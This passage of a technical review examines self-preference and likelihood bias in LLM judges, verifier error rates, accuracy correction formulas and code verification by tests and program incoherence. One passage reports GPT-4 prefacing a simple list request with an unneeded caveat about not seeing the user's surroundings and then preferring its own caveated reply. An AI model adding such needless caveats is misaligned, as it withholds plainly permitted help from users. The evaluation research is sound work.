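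To test whether familiarity explains self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. For each group, they compared how often the judge chose the first reply with how often people did. Four of the six open models they tested this way favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did.

Wataoka and colleagues also separated pairs that included the judge's own reply from pairs that didn't. At the same perplexity difference, four of the six judges treated their own replies and other models' replies about the same. All the models gave their own replies a lower perplexity on average. They concluded that judges favour familiar text, and that self-preference exists because a model's own text is familiar to it.

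The test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference, because its perplexities were unavailable. Of the six models tested, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had shown much self-preference. Another, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity replies more than people did and gave its own replies a lower perplexity, so it should also have favoured itself, but its self-preference score was slightly negative.

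The June 2025 version of the paper also covers several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose judgements were also affected by perplexity more than people's were. Chatbot Arena had no human ratings of replies from these models, so the researchers couldn't test whether perplexity explained the models' self-preference.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may favour its own replies because it writes and judges by similar standards. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own. It may have judged the replies by the same policy that led it to add the caveat. A reply that follows the judge's policy probably also has low perplexity under the judge, so perplexity would predict the preference even if it played no part in causing it.

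### How much self-preference there is to explain

Later studies found that some apparent self-preference has other causes, including the quality of the answers. *Who Judges Matters* compared four model families as judges of each other's answers, with no judge grading its own text. Qwen 2.5 wrote the best answers of the four and Yi 1.5 the worst, which skews a simple measure of how much more a judge supports its own family's answers than the others. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, with a difference of 16.0 percentage points, and Yi looked unbiased, at −0.4 points.

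The study therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three judges. After this correction, Yi and Qwen both had a family preference of 7.6 points, and the average over the four families was 6.7 points. In more than half of the comparisons, the judge changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. The study counted these as ties, which may hide some preference.

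Another cause of apparent self-preference is that judges are unreliable on hard questions. In a January 2026 comparison, Roytburg and colleagues replaced a judge's own inferior answer with another model's and found that this unreliability accounted for most of it. The share was about 99% on competition mathematics. On open-ended tasks, where some of the data came from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), it was 83% for translation, 79% for following instructions and 68% for truthfulness.

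GPT-4's results on news summaries were very different from its results in Chatbot Arena. It gave its own inferior summaries a 49.2% chance of winning, but it gave other models' inferior summaries a chance 17.8 points higher, so the 49.2% is not evidence of self-preference. This result covers only 59 pairs, and another model decided which summaries were better, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 is generally free of self-preference.

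The test also provides little evidence about likelihood bias. A judge may prefer likely text regardless of who wrote it. If the replacement answer is about as likely as the judge's own, that preference affects both comparisons equally and cancels out, so the judge could show no self-preference and still overrate likely text.

### Comparisons at similar perplexity

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested the familiarity explanation more directly in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In rubric grading, the judge decides separately whether a response meets each item on a list of criteria. Software could check each criterion for instructions from IFEval and programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, so the study didn't need human ratings. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, they used the majority vote of five judge models as the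 reference.

Self-preference can be measured as the ratio of a judge's false acceptance rate on criteria its own outputs failed to its average rate on criteria that unrelated models' outputs failed. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of the tests its own solutions failed and an average of 1.9% of the tests unrelated models' solutions failed, a ratio of about 20.

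A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also compared programs that were similarly hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 for programs that the 12 judges assessed correctly 50% to 80% of the time. Difficulty therefore explains some of GPT-5's self-preference on code, but a lot remains unexplained.

For the nine judges whose perplexities they could compute, Pombal and colleagues then sorted all the responses into quarters by their perplexity under each judge. If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be about 1 among responses with similar perplexity. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, they found these values:

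| Benchmark | Ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Self-preference therefore persisted on code, barely persisted on HealthBench and was absent on IFEval. The higher quarters contained too few of the judges' own responses for a reliable estimate. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 17.63 in the third quarter and zero in the fourth.

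Even the 1.48 might partly reflect perplexity. The lowest quarter covers a range of values, and a judge's own responses probably cluster at the bottom of it, so they may still be more familiar to the judge than the responses they are compared with. Narrower groups would test this better. The analysis also requires access to a model's probabilities, so it leaves out GPT-5, which has the strongest self-preference. The Chatbot Arena study likewise couldn't measure familiarity for the judge with the strongest self-preference.

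Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. Recognition may cause self-preference, but a judge might also say it wrote a program because the program looks correct or familiar.

The 61% reduction in *Who Judges Matters* suggests a larger role for likelihood. The study computed likelihood from only the first 400 characters of each answer. Such a rough measure can leave some of likelihood's effect in the family term, so the true reduction may be larger. But likely answers may also be better in ways the study's quality controls missed, in which case the 61% would overstate the effect of likelihood itself.

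### Answers in different languages

If judges prefer familiar text, they should also prefer English to languages that are rare in their training data, and perplexity should account for the preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. Each judge was told to ignore language and pick the better of two answers, one in English and one in another language. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English, whichever answer was correct.

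Perplexity explained only part of the preferences of M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages. The correlation between the perplexity difference and the model's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same perplexity difference, the model still tended to choose an English answer over a Chinese one.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues then predicted the judge's preference from perplexity alone, and again from perplexity and language together. Adding language improved the prediction most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and only a little for Chinese.

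Perplexity is hard to measure fairly here. A short answer from a dataset may have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently. To reduce this problem, the researchers had the judge answer each question itself, used GPT-4.1 to put the dataset's answer into the judge's phrasing, and computed perplexity only over the part that carried the answer. They couldn't check all the rewritten answers, and they note that errors in them would make perplexity look less important and language more important.

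Models often split words in rarer languages into more tokens, and the later tokens of a word can be easy to predict from the earlier ones. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, may therefore understate how unfamiliar Yoruba is to the judge. The remaining language bias is good evidence that perplexity is not a complete explanation, but weaker evidence against familiarity in a broader sense.

### The same text with a different author

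Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own wording from the task. Ten models each chose sets of 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200 story ideas, then graded all the sets. A simple classifier could still tell which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

Without labels, the judges did not favour their own sets after adjustment for set quality and judge leniency. The estimated preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, excluding two judges that gave nearly every set the same grades. Including them raised the estimate to 0.18, but it was no longer significant when self-preference was allowed to vary between judges.

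The researchers then told the judges which model had chosen each set, sometimes falsely. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had really chosen them. In a similar test on research proposals, this kind of label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

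Chae and colleagues take these results as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own choices should be familiar to it. But they did not measure perplexity, and a model may choose a story idea without assigning especially high probability to the sentence describing it. If self-preference comes from familiar wording, it should disappear when no model writes any of the text, as it did here.

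The labels are a stronger argument, because attributing the same sentences to a different author changed the grade, and the sentences' perplexity can't explain that. But most judges see no label, so this effect matters mainly when a system labels the text as the model's own, or when the model recognises its own text.

### Changing the wording but not the content

The best-supported part of the familiarity explanation is that several judges rate likely text higher than people do, including text from other models. The evidence that familiarity explains self-preference is weaker, because much of the apparent self-preference comes from answer quality and hard questions, and some of the rest remains when the texts have similar perplexity. It is still unknown whether likelihood itself changes a judge's grade, because the texts compared in all of these studies also differ in other ways.

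An experiment could test whether a judge's grades follow likelihood by taking one reply and writing several versions of similar length, with the same content in different words. People would have to confirm that the versions say the same thing equally well. The researchers would then compute each version's likelihood under the judge and compare it with the grade. Mahbub and Feng's synonym experiment came close to this, but didn't measure likelihood.

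Using two judges would control for differences in quality that people overlook. Suppose version X has a length-normalised likelihood of −0.6 under the first judge and −1.0 under the second, while version Y has −1.0 under the first and −0.6 under the second. If likelihood affects the grades, the first judge should prefer X and the second should prefer Y, whereas both should prefer X if it is simply better written.

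The effect would also have to be large enough to explain self-preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability per token 0.69 higher than other answers and received 6.7 percentage points more support. If the effect is linear, likelihood could explain this whole gap only if raising the average log-probability per token by 0.1 through wording alone added about one percentage point of support. If it added only a tenth of a point, likelihood would explain about a tenth of the family preference.

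The same method could test self-preference directly. Researchers could reword a judge's own reply until the judge assigned it no higher a likelihood than the competing reply. If the judge still preferred its own reply more than people did, familiar wording could not be the reason. The judge might instead be applying its own standards for a good reply, as GPT-4 may have done with the blue items.

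## How to use likelihood in an evaluation

An evaluator could use likelihood to flag questions that a model probably got wrong, choose among several answers to one question, predict which errors a verifier will miss, or audit a judge for bias. Each use relies on a different correlation with likelihood, so likelihood can be good for one and useless for another.

### What each use assumes

Flagging questions by likelihood requires only that less likely answers are wrong more often across a dataset. Zenn and Geiping found this on most of their benchmarks, largely regardless of the decoding method.

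Likelihood predicted the correctness of Gemma's trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.76. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, reviewing the least likely fifth of the answers would find about 44% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth. Likelihood tends to predict correctness less well on tasks where the model is less accurate, which are the tasks with the most errors to find.

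An evaluator can use likelihood to choose among answers to the same question only if it ranks those answers correctly. On most benchmarks likelihood doesn't, which is probably why probability-weighted votes often do worse than plain majority votes.

Judges' scores can have the same problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge picked the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice, partly because coarse scoring made 67% of the comparisons ties. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from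 21% to 61%.

Likelihood can predict which errors a verifier will miss only if it is linked to acceptance among wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues found no such link for Gemma's own trivia answers, where likelihood had an AUROC of 0.48 and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74. It is still not known whether the link exists for worked solutions.

Auditing a judge requires the likelihood that the judge itself assigns to each text and an independent reference, such as human ratings. If the judge overrates likely text, adding graded examples of its worst mistakes to the prompt may help.

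### Testing likelihood on a new task

An evaluator can check these assumptions on a sample from the task at hand:

1. Label the solutions by a method that doesn't involve the model, such as an answer key, a set of tests or human experts. A similar model would make some of the same mistakes as the verifier, and its labels would make the verifier look better than it is.
2. For each solution, record the likelihood score, the number of tokens, the verifier score and the final verdict. For short answers, also record a frequency-corrected score.
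3. Measure how well likelihood predicts the verdict among correct solutions and among incorrect ones separately, because likelihood and the verdict can both track correctness.
4. Sample several solutions per question and compare those that answer the same question. Only questions with both correct and incorrect solutions are useful for comparing likelihood with correctness.
5. Control for length and solver, for example by comparing solutions of similar length from the same solver. Length can lower both likelihood and acceptance without any direct link between them.
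6. Fit the threshold for the verdict on one set of questions and test it on another. All the solutions to a question should stay in the same set.
7. Compute uncertainty with questions as the unit, for example by repeatedly resampling whole questions together with all their solutions.

Step 3 needs more data than one might expect. With 100 accepted and 50 rejected errors, all from different questions, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a result of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about 0.4 to 0.6.

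Step 7 matters because solutions to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. With k solutions per question and a correlation of ρ between the correctness of any two of them, the variance of the measured accuracy is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent solutions. Suppose a model is right half the time, and an evaluator samples ten solutions for each of 200 questions, or 2,000 in total. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, but a calculation that treats the solutions as independent gives 1.1. Sampling two solutions for each of 1,000 questions would reduce the true standard error to 1.4 points with the same number of solutions to label.

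### From an acceptance rate to an accuracy

Gemma answered 75.5% of the trivia questions correctly, and as a verifier it accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, these rates give:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

Gemma accepts about 91% of the answers, and about 82% of those are correct, a verifier gain of about 6 points. Reporting the acceptance rate as Gemma's accuracy would overstate that accuracy by 15 points.

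If the verifier's two error rates are known, one can correct for them. As before, a is the solver's true accuracy, t the share of correct answers accepted and f the false acceptance rate. The acceptance rate is A = a × t + (1 − a) × f, and solving for a gives

a = (A − f) / (t − f).

Here that is (0.907 − 0.68) / (0.98 − 0.68), which recovers the 75.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates on a sample that people have labelled, correcting the accuracy, and giving a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the labelled sample and the test set.

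When t and f are close, small errors in the measured rates change the corrected accuracy a lot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting t − f with its own confidence interval. For Gemma, t − f is only 0.30, so an error of one point in the acceptance rate moves the corrected accuracy by 3.3 points. If the labelled sample gave a false acceptance rate of 62% instead of 68%, the corrected accuracy would be 80%. An estimate from 100 wrong answers could easily be off by those six points.

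Correcting one solver's measured accuracy with acceptance rates from another solver's answers can be worse than not correcting it at all. Gemma accepted only 31% of the plausible wrong answers that GPT-4o had written, compared with 68% of its own wrong answers. Suppose another solver is right 75.5% of the time, and Gemma accepts 98% of its correct answers and 31% of its wrong ones. Gemma then accepts 82% of the solver's answers overall. Correcting that figure with the 68% rate gives an accuracy of 45%, which is much further from the true 75.5% than the uncorrected 82%.

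*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* takes a large difference in t − f between two solvers as a sign that they should not share one set of rates. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the rates separately for each model-judge pair.

### Discarding unlikely answers

Likelihood did not distinguish Gemma's 167 accepted errors from its rejected ones. If an evaluator also discarded answers with a low likelihood, any cutoff would therefore remove about the same share of both.

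The next table again assumes normal curves. It also assumes that the AUROC for correctness is 0.76 and that likelihood is unrelated to the verdict, both among correct answers and among wrong ones.

| Cutoff on likelihood | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 740 | 167 | 82% |
| Discards 50% of wrong answers | 622 | 83 | 88% |
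| Discards 90% of wrong answers | 288 | 17 | 95% |

The middle cutoff halves the accepted errors only because it halves all the errors, and the verifier still accepts 68% of the wrong answers that remain. A cutoff that removed 90% of the accepted errors would also remove 61% of the accepted correct answers. Among answers to the same question, likelihood often doesn't predict correctness either. In those cases, a cutoff would remove correct and wrong answers in equal proportion, so the share of correct ones would stay the same.

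Stated confidence would probably make a worse second filter than likelihood, even though it predicts the verdict better. Gemma tended to be more confident about the errors it accepted, so a cutoff on confidence would mostly remove errors that Gemma rejects anyway. By a similar calculation, a cutoff that removes half of all errors would remove about 73% of the rejected ones but only 39% of the accepted ones.

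### Selecting and grading with the same model

An evaluation could unintentionally use likelihood twice if a system picks the solutions to which a model assigns the highest likelihood, and the same model or a similar one then grades them. If both steps miss the same errors, the grading adds little evidence that the solutions are correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Of its 40 errors, 20 are slips and 20 come from false beliefs. A likelihood cutoff keeps all the correct answers and all the errors from false beliefs, but only 2 of the slips. The same model then grades these 82 answers. It accepts every correct answer and every error from a false belief, and it rejects 90% of the slips. It therefore accepts about 98% of the 82 answers, although only 73% of the 82 are correct.

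Each check alone would let through 22 of the 40 errors, or 55%. If the checks were independent, 55% of those 22, or about 12 errors, would pass both, and 83% of the accepted answers would be correct. But both checks miss the false beliefs, so about 20 errors pass both and only 75% of the accepted answers are correct.

Selection also changes the grader's error rate. In this example, the grader accepts 55% of all incorrect solutions but 92% of the incorrect solutions that pass the likelihood cutoff. An evaluator who uses both steps should therefore measure the grader's error rates on selected solutions.

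Two checks provide independent evidence only if a wrong answer that passes one is no more likely to pass the other. Likelihood and the verdict seem to have come close to this on Gemma's trivia answers, where they were almost unrelated among the errors. But Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more errors from solvers whose text they scored as more likely, so one can't assume independence for worked solutions. Step 3 of the procedure tests for independence directly.

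### Running the program

For code, an alternative to using likelihood is to run the program on tests. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, compared two rules for when a model should rewrite its program. Under one rule, the model rewrote the program if a probe on the model's activations indicated high uncertainty, and under the other, if the program failed the tests. The researchers had trained the probe to predict whether several programs for the same problem would behave differently. Both rules allowed up to five attempts.

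This table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Benchmark and model | No rewriting | Rewriting when uncertain | Rewriting after failed tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, Llama-3.2-3B | 39 | 29 | 45 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 81 | 77 | 87 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 61 | 58 | 87 |
| BigCodeBench, Llama-3.2-3B | 27 | 24 | 37 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30 | 26 | 37 |
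| BigCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 18 | 24 | 38 |

Rewriting when uncertain lowered accuracy in five of the six cases. The probe's output was only weakly correlated with correctness, so it probably flagged many correct programs that the model had written by greedy decoding, and random sampling then replaced some of them with wrong ones. On HumanEval, this rule also took longer than rewriting after failed tests for all three models.

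The losses are small in absolute terms. The HumanEval test used 31 problems, so each problem is worth 3.23 percentage points. One model lost three problems and the other two lost one each. The models were also small, with at most about 3 billion parameters.

Running tests improves the score partly because the same tests decide when the model stops rewriting its program and whether that program counts as correct, so the model never replaces a program that passes them. A fairer comparison would use one set of tests for rewriting and a hidden set for scoring.

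The study also compared several uncertainty scores. The closest to likelihood is average token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step. Its correlation with correctness was between −0.22 and −0.42. A score called P(True) correlated much more strongly for two of the models, at 0.84 and 0.78. But this score is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, so it isn't the model's judgement of its own answer and can't replace the tests.

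Rakasi and colleagues suggest that cheap uncertainty scores could help decide when to run expensive tests. That seems reasonable, but they didn't try it.

### Other verifiers and disagreeing programs

When there are no tests, a verifier from another model family usually works better than the solver itself, as Lu and colleagues showed. They also found that verification consistently helped more on mathematical and logical tasks than on others, so changing the verifier may do less for factual questions. A verifier from another family will still miss errors that both models make.

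For code, one can also sample several programs and see whether they behave alike. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define incoherence as the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. The error is the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input. They prove that

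incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

If two programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, which is twice the error rate. So if two programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate is at least 15%.

The proof assumes that every input has exactly one correct output. This assumption fails if a task asks for any shortest route through a maze, because two correct programs can return different routes. The bound also doesn't guarantee that low incoherence means low error, because if all the programs make the same mistake, the incoherence is zero however large the error is.

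Agreement among a model's programs for the same task is a good sign that they are correct, but far from proof. Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. On tasks where they found at least one wrong output, the programs disagreed 69% of the time on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. When all the programs agreed, the average error was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

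More programs catch more errors, at a higher price. These are the results for GPT-4o, where the cost covers the whole MBPP benchmark:

| Programs per task | Tasks with errors detected, MBPP | Tasks with errors detected, HumanEval | Cost, MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 |

More random sampling helped as well. With ten programs, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%.

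Ranking the 16 models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by true error, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. The models ranged in strength from Ministral 8B to Claude 4 Opus, so this doesn't show that incoherence can separate two models of similar strength. A model that repeats the same mistakes in every sample would also rank too high.

When a task's programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, so an evaluator still has to choose between them. The study didn't compare incoherence with likelihood, but incoherence has the practical advantage of not requiring access to token probabilities.

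### Which commercial models expose token probabilities

The most capable commercial models mostly don't provide token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of November 2026, developers have to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so their token probabilities are unavailable.

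Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists token probabilities among the features ignored in these calls, and the response field for them is always empty.

Dong (2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. By August 2026, a developer called J_Kvt had reported on Google's forum that the newer models no longer returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that this was intended for all 3.x models. The thread doesn't cover Gemini 4.

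The feature that Dong announced gives probabilities for the tokens the model has just chosen and their top alternatives. An evaluator can use these to compute the likelihood score of a new solution, and the verifier score if both Yes and No are among the alternatives. But auditing a judge requires the likelihood of text the model didn't write, which the feature doesn't give. For that, the evaluator needs a model with downloadable weights, possibly as a stand-in for the real judge.

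Some useful quantities can be estimated without token probabilities. Repeating a verification and counting the verdicts estimates the average probability of Yes over many chains of reasoning. If 14 of 20 runs accept a solution, the estimate is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 points. Sampling many solutions and counting their final answers estimates how likely each answer is, but this works poorly for rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% has an 18% chance of appearing in 20 samples.

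Each sample may need its own call. Anthropic's compatibility route, for example, returns only one response per call. It also rejects temperatures below 1 on newer Claude models.

Evaluators can also ask the model how confident it is. In the Gemma trivia experiment, stated confidence predicted correctness about as well as likelihood did, and it was better calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 for stated confidence and 0.20 for likelihood. But in the small code models that Rakasi and colleagues tested, stated confidence was only weakly related to correctness.

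None of these substitutes measures how likely a particular wording is, so an outside evaluator can't directly measure likelihood bias in a judge such as GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator can only test whether rewording a response changes its grade.
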